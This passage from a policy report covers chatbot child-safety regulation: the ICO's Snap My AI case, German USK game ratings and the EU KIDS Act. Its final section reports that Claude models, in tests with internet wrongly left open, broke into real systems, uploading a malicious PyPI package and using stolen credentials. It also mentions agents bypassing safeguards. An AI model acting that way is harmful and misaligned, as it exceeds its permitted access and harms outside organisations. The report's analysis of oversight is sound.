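In response to the last allegation, Snap said that the high rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the risk to teenagers had been rated medium at meetings in February 2023, and that somebody had recorded it wrongly. Nobody noticed the error in the next three versions. The ICO pointed out inconsistencies in Snap's account and noted that such an important error had survived a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". It nevertheless accepted the explanation and found no breach of the duty to consult.

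Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. It described step by step how data moved through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It covered seven general risks, including harmful or misleading answers and teenagers' excessive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. For each risk, Snap gave the likelihood, the severity, its countermeasures, the risk that remained and the alternatives it had rejected. In a separate part, Snap assessed the risks to teenagers under each of the code's 15 standards. For example, it rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content as high without countermeasures and medium with them.

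Some of the measures affected the product. Snap used the lower of a user's declared and estimated ages to instruct the model how to answer, and tried to make My AI less useful for doing a child's homework. In December 2023 Snap introduced a revised notice for first-time users. By February 2024 parents could also switch off the chatbot on a teenager's account.

The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without a fine or a final enforcement notice. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), ICO executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". The warning was fairly mild, given that the law requires a DPIA before the processing starts and Snap produced one that satisfied the ICO almost nine months after launch. The ICO called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" but made no final finding that they had broken the law.

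### What the ICO examined

The ICO worked from Snap's DPIAs, internal documents, letters, written arguments, the witness statement and a hearing. In its decision, the ICO does not mention any test of My AI by its staff or on their behalf. The closest thing to evidence of how My AI behaved is Snap's daily log of problems with the chatbot's responses, which the ICO cited to show that users were sharing sensitive information.

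The ICO also did not decide whether Snap's main conclusions were correct. Snap had concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. That is doubtful for a product that an internal document described as an "AI best friend". The ICO took no position on this and treated the discussion as evidence that Snap had considered the question. It did not assess whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data.

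Some of Snap's claims would have been easy to check. A tester could have checked the age setting by opening one account as a 15-year-old and another as an adult, asking both about alcohol a few hundred times and comparing the answers. Ofcom is planning similar work on other services. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) announces accounts for fictional 13- to 17-year-olds on social media and video platforms, alongside separate research on chatbots.

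The legal question in the case was whether Snap had carried out a proper risk assessment, so the ICO did not have to decide whether My AI was safe. It cleared only the assessment document, which limits the case's value as a precedent for testing AI.

### Does a DPIA reward paperwork?

Snap's early DPIAs for My AI gave one-word ratings without reasons. Its fifth gave reasons at length, and the ICO was satisfied. Critics can argue that a company with good lawyers could presumably write a detailed DPIA that satisfied the ICO even if its chatbot were dangerous.

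Defenders reply that writing a DPIA is supposed to change the product. The code warns companies against treating the assessment as a "rubber stamp or tick-box exercise", and Snap did add protections for teenagers once it had to list them. Lawyers who advise companies took the case seriously. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, said the exchanges between Snap and the ICO had led to a "significantly improved" assessment. Boardman's *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* presented the decision as guidance well beyond Snap.

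A written assessment also creates evidence. Snap's own table, with its high rating for teenagers, was one of the reasons the ICO opened the investigation. A company that writes no assessment takes a risk too. According to Lewis Silkin, the ICO fined Reddit in 2026 partly because it had no DPIA on risks to children before January 2025.

Courts can also review the substance of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court held that a DPIA must rest on reasonable enquiry, and that a company or authority fails in its duty if it works from a "demonstrably false" starting point.

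These replies show that a DPIA is worth having, but not that it is enough. Nobody can show that a claim about a chatbot's behaviour is false until somebody tests it. A stronger version of the method would require test results for every measure the company says reduces a risk, and the regulator would repeat a sample of the tests. Outside testers could then use the DPIA to decide what to test.

### Counting design changes

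Supporters of the code point to product changes in the summer of 2021, shortly before the code's transition period ended. Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, and YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17. The timing suggests that the code had some influence, but the companies made these changes in many countries, and American politicians were also pressing them over children's safety.

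The available counts cover a later period. In April 2024 the ICO launched its Children's code strategy, a programme of pressure on social media and video platforms. The ICO's *Children's code strategy interim impact review* (2025) found that eight platforms had since improved their data protection practices, affecting at least 747,000 British children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17. It estimated that these changes and others still being planned could benefit up to 3 million child users.

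A month later the ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reported that improvements had affected over three million child users. By August 2026 the figure was close to five million, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). The improvements included changes to location sharing on Snapchat and Instagram. These numbers cannot be read as a simple trend, because a count of users may include the same child once for every app, and the earlier estimate of 747,000 was a minimum.

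It is harder still to tell what caused the changes. In its interim review, the ICO says only that they are "at least partially attributable" to its strategy, and it is assessing its own work. During the same period, Ofcom began enforcing the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children, and the EU was pressing the same platforms under the DSA. A better study would compare a platform's British version with its version in countries that have no such rules, but when a platform makes a change worldwide, there is little difference to measure.

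The counts also measure how many children the changes reached rather than how many benefited, so a child whose location setting changed counts as affected even if no one would have misused the location. 5Rights notes that the ICO has not confirmed that any service complies with all 15 standards, and it blames piecemeal enforcement. Still, the counts are reasonable evidence that a regulator can get services to change default settings at scale. Default settings are easy to check, unlike a chatbot's conduct over a long conversation.

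### The ICO and generative AI since My AI

Since the My AI case, the ICO has turned from a single chatbot to the companies that build the underlying models. In 2025 it began supervising 11 developers, chosen for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes by October 2026. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way.

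The ten companies agreed to give clearer information, make it easier for people to exercise their rights over their data, and assess their safeguards more rigorously. The ICO is monitoring their progress. These commitments could help children as well as adults, but they mainly concern personal data and do not set a standard for how a chatbot should treat a distressed 14-year-old.

Memory and personalisation are becoming higher priorities for the ICO. *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (Brandstätter, May 2026) reports the regulator's interest in how chatbots collect and use individuals' data over time. *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (DIGIT, 2026) lists personalised chatbots, including those for role-play and companionship, among the ICO's priorities, and reports that the ICO is conducting research with the public.

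The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. In March, the government was still drafting the secondary legislation that would require the code, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). In August, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* that the ICO was planning research on AI's impact on children, whose results were expected to inform the code.

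AI agents, which can use tools and act on websites with little supervision, will also influence the code. After reports that agents had bypassed safeguards and entered outside systems, the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO also asked developers and other experts to submit evidence on agents by 20 November 2026. The new code will do more for child safety if it specifies what evidence a company needs before rating a chatbot's risk to children as low.

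## Examination before release: from game ratings to the EU KIDS Act

The ICO did not have complete copies of Snap's risk assessments for My AI until more than three months after teenagers had begun using the chatbot. Supporters of pre-release examination would have delayed the chatbot until it had been examined. Germany already has a procedure of this kind for video games, with outsiders as the examiners. In the EU KIDS Act, the European Commission has instead proposed that providers assess their own chatbots before launch.

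### The case for examining products first

A regulator that acts only after launch often learns of a fault because it has already harmed a child. The regulator also has less leverage by then. A company that wants permission to launch has every reason to answer questions quickly, but after launch the company has revenue to protect and users who would resent losing the product.

LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying that the Act is "reversing the burden of proof", so that platforms must show that they are safe by design. In July 2026, before the Commission published the Act's text, an expert panel backed by von der Leyen recommended EU-wide limits on social media for children under 13. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, reports that the panel's recommendations would also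 shift responsibility for children's safety onto the platforms.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies, welcomes the proposal in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026). It argues that existing EU law does not deal adequately with emotional dependency on chatbots or with harmful answers to children in a crisis. But it wants the protections to be "independently verified", meaning that someone other than the provider would have to check them.

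Examination also has drawbacks. It delays good products as well as bad ones, and if every new version has to be examined before release, it also delays updates that fix dangerous faults. A label can also make parents more confident than the examination justifies.

### How a game gets its German age rating

Under Germany's Youth Protection Act, a shop may sell an unlabelled game on disc only to adults. A publisher that wants teenage customers therefore needs a rating from the USK, the games industry's self-regulation body. The procedure has five steps.

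1. The publisher submits a version with all its content, together with material that helps the testers to reach every part of it, such as cheat codes, saved games and a walkthrough.
2. A USK tester plays the game and prepares a presentation for the committee. It covers the story, the typical course of play and the scenes most likely to affect the rating. The tester does not vote.
3. Four youth protection experts, who come from fields such as youth work and education and are independent of the games industry, meet with a permanent representative of the states' youth authorities. They watch the presentation, put questions to the tester and recommend an age: 0, 6, 12, 16 or 18.
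4. The state representative either adopts the recommendation, which turns it into an official decision of the federal states, or appeals against it.
5. The publisher can appeal too. A new committee with different members then considers the game, and there is a further level of review above that. A publisher that still objects can go to an administrative court.

The committee can also refuse to label a game that might belong on the federal list of harmful media. The federal agency BzKJ cannot put a labelled game on that list, which gives publishers another reason to cooperate.

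The USK is an industry body, but its procedure gives the state more control than the FSM's does. The state's representative takes part in the rating before a game goes on sale, and no rating takes effect without that person's signature.

The procedure also separates finding evidence from judging it. The tester spends hours or days with the game and knows it best, while the committee has experience of children and has not grown used to the violence on the screen. But the committee depends heavily on the tester's selection, so if the tester misses a brutal scene, the committee probably will too. The publisher's duty to supply everything reduces this risk, and once a game has sold thousands of copies, players will soon find anything the publisher held back.

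### Chat, purchases and pressure to keep playing

For most of the USK's history, its examiners judged what appeared on the screen. A 2021 reform of the Youth Protection Act expanded the criteria to include risks from how a game works, and the USK has applied the wider criteria since January 2023. Examiners now consider whether strangers can contact a child through chat, whether the game sells random items for real money, and whether it pressures players to return every day. They also take account of precautions such as parental controls and spending limits.

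The football game *EA Sports FC 24* shows the effect. Earlier games in the series had the lowest age rating because football matches contain little that would frighten a small child. The USK rated *FC 24* for ages 12 and up, citing purchases with random contents and pressure to play a lot.

The committee identified a mechanism in the game known to encourage compulsive play and raised the age limit. It did not need evidence that the game had made any particular child play compulsively, which makes the decision a useful precedent for AI companions.

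### Ratings by questionnaire

Developers publish too many apps for committees to play each one, so the USK and rating bodies in other countries founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013. A developer who submits an app to a participating store, such as Google Play, fills in a questionnaire on topics such as violence, sexual content, drugs, gambling, contact between users and purchases. Software turns the answers into a rating for each region at once. The same app can receive different age ratings in Germany and the United States because the rating bodies weigh the answers differently.

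An app can be published without anyone from a rating body opening it. The bodies check a selection of apps after publication, particularly popular ones and those that attract complaints. They can correct a wrong rating, and the store then shows the new one.

This is a reasonable trade-off for ordinary apps, because a developer knows whether a puzzle game contains blood and a false answer is easy to expose. A chatbot's developer may answer honestly and still be wrong, because whether the app contains sexual content depends on what users type and how well the filters work. Yet a chatbot on Google Play gets its age label from the questionnaire, not from a USK committee. The German youth mode for operating systems will also rely on automated ratings, so this weakness will matter more once phones begin to block apps by age.

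### What makes a game examinable

A committee can examine a game because the publisher can submit a fixed version, and even a large game has a limited number of scenes, characters and lines of dialogue. A tester with cheat codes can see nearly all the important ones, and a second tester who follows the same route will find the same things.

A chatbot has no fixed stock of content to examine. If a child had only ten plausible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could take 10<sup>20</sup> different courses, before counting variation in the chatbot's answers. Examiners could not test them all, so they would have to sample conversations and infer how the rest would go.

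Updates complicate the procedure even for games. The committee's label applies to the version it examined. Small repairs do not require a new assessment, but substantial new content does. A list of new levels and characters is usually a good guide to whether a game has changed substantially. The size of a change may be a poor guide for a chatbot, because its developer might alter the tone of every conversation by changing a few lines of hidden instructions, or replace the whole model without much affecting the behaviour that matters to children.

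Online game ratings offer a partial solution. The USK cannot predict what strangers will write in a game's chat, so its examiners check who can use the chat, whether parents can switch it off, and how a child reports abuse. Examiners could likewise inspect a chatbot's memory, reminders, age settings and procedure for responding to a suicidal user. This would be more realistic than trying to examine every possible conversation, though they would still have to test whether the procedure works.

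### What the EU KIDS Act covers

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* also concentrates on design. Published on 17 September 2026 with an analysis of its likely effects, it has the stated aims of protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems and replacing diverging national rules with common ones. According to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), who write for the European Parliament's research service, the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions before the proposal. The AI Act, the DSA and data protection law could each apply to parts of the problem.

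The focus on design has a constitutional reason. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a legal overview from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, that youth media protection traditionally judged individual pieces of content, which was up to the member states as part of their power over culture. Default settings and reward mechanisms depend much less on national taste, so the Commission can regulate them as a matter of the single market. An EU version of the USK, with a committee in Brussels judging the content of each work, would be much harder to justify on that basis.

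As an EU regulation, the Act would apply directly in every member state. It would cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, app stores, online games and gaming platforms, AI companions and general conversational chatbots, and some of its rules would address operating systems. It would apply to any of these services that people in the EU can use, wherever the provider is based. Non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services would be exempt. The Act would also not cover messaging services, which Dreyer finds remarkable because much unwanted contact with children happens there.

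Most press coverage concerned the age limits. Teenagers could open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms from the age of 15. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds with a limit of one hour a day, which parents could shorten but not extend. Children under 13 could not have accounts, apart from supervised access to video services made for younger children.

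There is no such minimum age for chatbots. Galissaire calls the Commission's approach to them notably different and asks whether it fits how children use them. The difference is defensible, since a chatbot can help a 12-year-old with fractions. But it means that protecting children who use chatbots depends almost entirely on how well the design duties work.

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that those duties apply to every user unless the provider has established through age assurance that the person is over 18. A company that doesn't check ages would have to give adults the protected version too. *The EU KIDS Act* (Euronews, 2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Peter Caddock, warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new obligations. The ICO's code has a similarly wide reach.

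### Article 14: the duties for chatbots

The proposal takes most of its definitions from the Digital Markets Act, an earlier EU law on dominant platforms, but adds its own for "AI companion" and "general conversational chatbot". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds the line between the two hard to predict. The distinction has little effect, because Article 14 imposes the same duties on both when minors can use them, so a provider would gain nothing by presenting a companion as a general assistant. It matters more which products fall outside both definitions.

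Article 14 would require the following:

- **Emotional dependency.** Providers must avoid design features and system behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory.** By default, the system may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. The ban extends to conclusions drawn from those conversations, so a provider could not delete the transcript and keep a note that the user seems lonely.
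- **Assessment before deployment.** Providers must assess the risks before they release the system.
- **Monitoring.** They must continue to watch for risks after release. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from this duty, but not from the assessment before release.
- **Placement in other services.** A social network, video platform or game may not activate a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Opting out must be easy.

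The last duty would have affected My AI. In 2023 Snap pinned the chatbot to the top of users' chat lists, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it.

The small-firm exemption is harder to defend. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A company of that size can build a companion app on another company's model and reach many teenagers. Dependency develops over weeks, so the evidence would come from monitoring after release. The exemption removes that monitoring for the companies least likely to have tested thoroughly beforehand. A threshold based on the number of young users would fit the risk better.

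Public statements about the Act have gone further than its text. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer play the part of human friends to minors. Roeingh reads Article 14 more narrowly, as allowing companionship and emotional engagement and banning only design that is likely to turn them into dependency.

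### Who does the assessing

The provider itself carries out the assessment that Article 14 requires before release, so this is not external testing. The assessment resembles the British DPIA but covers the system's effects on children generally, not only the use of their data.

| Procedure | Who assesses the product before release | When an outsider first has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| USK game rating | USK testers and a committee with a state representative | Before release |
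| IARC app rating | The developer, in a questionnaire | Possibly never; rating bodies check a selection after release |
| ICO children's code | The company, in its DPIA | Before release only if it reports a high risk that it is not reducing |
| Article 14 of the KIDS Act | The provider | No fixed point; authorities can investigate |

According to LaCasse, the proposal would require very large platforms to submit compliance plans to the Commission and have an independent auditor examine any new product or service. The Commission could order corrections based on the auditor's report. If the audit has to be complete before launch, this requirement would be much closer to the USK's procedure.

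It is unclear how many chatbots the audit would cover. LaCasse includes AI companions and chatbots, but only those offered by very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app with two million teenage users would fall far below that threshold. ChatGPT is large enough, but on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine, not as a platform. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the DSA will require annual audits of ChatGPT anyway, by auditors whom OpenAI selects. An annual audit can easily come months after a new feature is released.

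Supervision would also depend on the type of service. Under Article 34, the authorities that enforce the DSA would supervise social media, video platforms, gaming platforms and app stores. The AI Act's supervisors, which include national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, would oversee AI companions and general chatbots. Galissaire explains that these bodies would enforce the new duties with their existing powers, which for the AI Office include evaluating certain models. A chatbot inside a social network could therefore have one supervisor for its behaviour and another for how the network presents it.

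This choice helps external testing because authorities that deal with AI models are more likely than a commission built to judge films to have the staff and computing power to run thousands of conversations. But they may know less about 13-year-olds. The USK solves that problem by putting youth workers and teachers on its committees, and Article 34's arrangement could do the same without much difficulty.

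According to LaCasse, the Commission would have to conclude investigations within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. These sanctions may lead providers to take their own assessments seriously, but they are not a way to check before launch whether an assessment is right.

### Can anyone test for dependency?

Roeingh's main objection to Article 14 is that neither providers nor authorities know where attachment ends and dependency begins. A companion that tells a lonely child it missed them and promises always to be there may comfort the child or lead them to see less of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

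It is also difficult to decide what counts as simulating a relationship. Warm, agreeable answers can be enough to make a chatbot feel like a friend, even if it never calls itself one, and that manner comes partly from how companies train language models. Article 14 does not expressly address training, which Roeingh sees as a gap because training contributes to the risk.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, draws on tests of Replika, Character AI and My AI. It traces the risk to particular features: memory, the mirroring of users' feelings, human-like design and constant availability. A provider can list such features and switch each one off.

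Measuring actual dependency before release is much harder. Suppose 1% of teenagers became dependent on a plain chatbot within two months and 2% on a version that simulates affection. A trial would need about 2,300 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to expose half the teenagers to the suspected harm, and the company might replace the model before the trial ended.

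Article 14 offers a way around this because it covers features "likely to" create dependency. A tester can run long simulated conversations and count how often the chatbot claims to be hurt when the user leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or discourages time with friends. The USK applies the same logic to random purchases. This approach would catch the crude cases but miss a chatbot that is simply pleasant, patient and available at any hour. For that kind of dependency, monitoring after release is probably the only source of good evidence.

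Even the crude cases need a standard, though. If each provider chooses its own list of warning signs and its own acceptable rate, almost any product can pass. The Future of Life Institute asks for protections that are clearly defined as well as independently verified. Outside testers need the definition to verify that a provider complies.

### Memory and the child in crisis

Roeingh cites the proposal's reason for the memory rule, which is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Lasting memory also makes a companion seem to know the user, because without it the companion would start each conversation with no record of earlier ones.

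But forgetting can be dangerous for a child in crisis. If a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts last night asks today how many tablets are in a packet of painkillers, a chatbot with no record of that conversation may assume the child has a headache.

The Commission anticipated this objection, so Article 14 allows the use of earlier conversations where safety requires it. This exception solves the legal problem better than the technical one, because a system can use a warning sign later only if it recognises and stores it when it first appears. Experts at the BzKJ's meeting noted that chatbots often miss indirect hints. A chatbot that keeps only what it identifies as a warning would therefore lose the hints that a careful person would have put together over several evenings.

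Providers could store more conversations and restrict how the chatbot can use them. A separate safety system might process the last month's conversations while the companion has access only to the current one. This would still protect children from a chatbot that exploits what they told it in earlier conversations, but it would leave a large store of intimate data about them, which the rule is partly meant to prevent.

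This conflict is easy to test. A tester can open two accounts, one with memory on and one with it off, mention self-harm indirectly in both on the first evening, and compare the answers on the second. Legislators could learn from the results, before the Act takes effect, how wide the exception needs to be.

### Does Europe need another law?

Some critics accept the aim but doubt that a new law is the way to achieve it. In its statement *EU KIDS Act*, Medienanstalt Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, one of Germany's state media authorities, calls for protecting children instead of adding more rules, and argues that effective protection requires applying existing European law consistently. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe makes a similar complaint about overlap and duplication, according to LaCasse.

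A growing number of EU laws apply to the same products. Galissaire points out that a single product or design feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law. Data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data. In November 2026 the Commission presented another digital law, on consumer protection, and *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026) reports that it also contains rules for video games. Article 34 of the KIDS Act calls for coordination among the authorities.

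Critics can fairly ask to see the results of existing rules before supporting new duties, and this objection is strongest for social media. Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms to protect minors. The Commission has published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do it and has opened proceedings against several large companies. The usual reply is that the guidelines are not binding and that the KIDS Act would turn parts of them into binding rules.

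The objection is weaker for chatbots. Article 28 covers online platforms, a category that does not fit stand-alone companion apps well because their users talk only to the software. The AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but its drafters did not have children's relationships with chatbots in mind. Even if existing law were enforced consistently, most providers would have no specific duty to assess emotional dependency before release.

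Other critics object to the age checks that would let adults leave the protected version. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, said that age verification was no "silver bullet" and raised serious privacy concerns. CCIA Europe warned that collections of identity data linking children to their parents would attract criminals. In answer to such concerns, the Commission expects to release an age verification app by the end of 2026 that is meant to prove a user's age without revealing more.

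*Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre (EPC), makes the opposite complaint. It calls the Act a good start but notes that adults face many of the same tactics with much less protection.

### Germany's position and the negotiations

On 13 October 2026 the German federal government set out its key points on youth media protection. It supports the KIDS Act in principle and has three demands for the negotiations. It wants children under 13 to generally have no access to social networks. It wants the Act to follow a strict version of safety by design, with addictive features banned and recommendation systems off until the user turns them on. It also wants the most important parts of the DSA guidelines to become binding.

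The second demand is the clearest German endorsement of acting before release. Its stated purpose is to prevent harmful services from being developed and brought to market. None of the three demands mentions chatbots by name, and AI companions appear only in the description of what the Act would cover. The demands also don't include examination of products by an outside body before launch, although Germany has had such a procedure for games for decades.

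Until the EU sets a minimum age for social media, the German government plans a national rule that would generally keep children under 13 off social networks. The rule would make exceptions for services that are demonstrably suitable for them and set graduated limits for those between 13 and 18. The government also plans to offer age verification from 2027 through the German version of the EU's digital identity wallet. All these plans depend on available money and on the division of powers between the federal government and the states.

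The KIDS Act is at an early stage. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invited comments in the autumn, and the Future of Life Institute dated its submission 7 December 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the text before it becomes law, and they can still change any of it. The most useful amendment for external testing would be fairly small. It would require providers to hand over their pre-release assessment and the test conversations behind it, and an outside body would repeat a sample of the tests before the chatbot was opened to children.

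## The case against using child-protection law as a model for general-purpose AI

Critics raise two objections to using youth media protection as a model for AI. The first, made mostly by American opponents of child-safety bills, is that such rules fail children and burden everyone else. The second is that examiners who check what a child sees on a screen may miss whether an AI system helps with weapons or break-ins to computer systems, or deceives its developer.

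### Do chatbot bills repeat the mistakes of social media laws?

Ambrose (2026) makes the critics' case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose accepts that the suicides of children who used chatbots show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are reusing social media rules that did not work, mainly age checks, content limits and bans. Ambrose cites research suggesting that two-thirds of underage Australians still had access to social media after their country's ban. An opinion piece in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the use of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by up to 1,400% in Britain after age checks began. Neither figure is conclusive, because the Australian one implies that about a third of underage users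 no longer had access, and the British one does not show how many of the new VPN users were children.

The loss of privacy falls largely on adults. A service that has to treat minors differently must sort all its users by age, so adults have to prove that they are adults. *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to a Senate committee from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, points out that age verification companies have already suffered several data breaches. EFF warns that the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors, could shut out people without a current ID. Estimating age is less intrusive, but even a low error rate can affect many people. If a chatbot had 50 million adult users and wrongly classed 2% of them as minors, a million adults would have to show their faces or documents to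 get the full service.

When a law defines harm vaguely, a company's safest course is to block a whole subject, which could deprive children too of accurate answers about depression, eating disorders or sexuality. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that chatbots are available when friends and relatives are not.

Loose definitions add to the problem. The CHAT Act, a Senate bill aimed at AI companions, originally covered ChatGPT and even Apple's Siri. Its sponsor has since introduced a version with separate tiers for different kinds of chatbot, so legislators can evidently fix this fault without abandoning the bill.

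Ambrose is less convincing on flattery. Several bills would restrict chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Ambrose objects that users prefer such chatbots, citing a study in which users preferred them even when the advice was bad. That finding seems more a reason to worry about teenagers than to leave the design alone.

The last complaint is about the number of laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the American states this year and describes the requirements as increasingly fragmented. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow them all, but a start-up may not be able to. In Europe, Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) cites an industry insider who similarly expects more digital rules to hurt smaller European developers.

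Youth protection law does not have to be fragmented, however. Germany's 16 states avoided fragmentation by agreeing on a treaty, the JMStV. The United States could pass a federal law, but Congress removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill after many states objected, StateScoop reports.

### Free speech and private conversations

Civil liberties groups add a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to speak, and American courts apply it to minors too. The Kids Online Safety Act, another Senate bill, would require online services to take reasonable care not to expose young people to certain harms, and state attorneys general could enforce it. EFF expects companies to close forums on addiction or eating disorders to avoid lawsuits, including those where people help each other recover.

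US courts have split on laws meant to protect children online. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on children's use of social media, according to Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*. EFF says that federal courts have largely blocked state design codes as well, and a federal appeals court has applied similar reasoning to compelled risk reports. But the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check requirement in 2025, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas noted in a later case. Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025) complains that judges have become too tolerant of such laws. A US legislature that applied German-style age ratings to chatbots would therefore run a serious legal risk, though the law might survive.

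EFF's most original objection is to monitoring. The CHATBOT Act, also before the Senate, would require AI companies to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations and tools to analyse them. EFF calls this archive a target for hackers, and Ambrose worries about teenagers whose parents do not have their best interests in mind. EFF also objects to a clause in the Youth AI Privacy Act that lets companies collect minors' personal data to test for harm to users. External testers can avoid most of this last objection by writing the child's side of the conversation themselves, as those who use test accounts already do.

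### The reply from child-safety groups

Child-safety advocates answer that the alternative to imperfect rules has been almost no rules. Common Sense Media argues that Congress has passed no law to protect children from addictive social media, while AI products have become more sophisticated and less safe for them. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI work, told a congressional subcommittee that other countries build safeguards into chatbots by default. At the same hearing, Matthew Raine, whose son died by suicide after growing isolated while talking to a chatbot, called parental controls "the very, very minimum", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His point was that such controls leave the product unchanged.

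Advocates also have reason to distrust some requests for narrower definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules so that they exempt some of the companies' main products. An exemption for a shop's customer service bot is sensible, but a similar clause could exempt a chatbot that millions of teenagers use.

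Some bills are written to address the privacy objection. According to the Office of Senator Curtis (2026), the SAFE KIDS Act would limit what companies may do with the data from age checks, and would treat users as children unless a company had verified that they were adults. Providers would assess the risks to children before launch, before each major update and every year. Adults who wanted the unrestricted version would still have to prove their age.

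On balance, the American critics make a good case against strict age checks and vague content rules, but they say much less against testing. Ambrose praises a Utah law that involves licensed therapists in developing mental health chatbots and requires tests to ensure that the output poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. EFF suggests Congress could learn from a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how AI companies test their products. Ambrose's main alternative to age checks, an operating system setting that identifies child users to apps, closely resembles the youth mode that Germany has just made law.

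*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from CSMaP at New York University, takes a similarly mixed view of design codes, which may adapt better to generative AI than older rules but are underspecified and may be hard to enforce. These weaknesses are an argument for a clear test standard.

### Dangers that do not appear on the user's screen

The objection about the hazard is harder to answer. Youth protection testers take the place of the child and look at what the child would see. This works because a film, game or message harms the child through what the child sees.

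Some grave AI risks would be visible on screen, as harmful media content is. A chatbot could display instructions for building a bomb, which the JMStV already bans for users of any age. But a public chatbot normally runs behind filters, so a refusal does not show what the model could do if someone removed or evaded them. An agent can work for hours between a request and its final summary, and the user may read only the summary. Developers also use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access.

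Even after a product is released, its misuse is visible mainly to the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations, attempts at biological misuse and other abuse of its Claude models that its staff found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A tester with a separate account could not see those users' conversations.

### The Claude models that entered real systems

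In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" tests built by an outside partner, in which a model has to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target machine. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

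In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter the database of a real security company.

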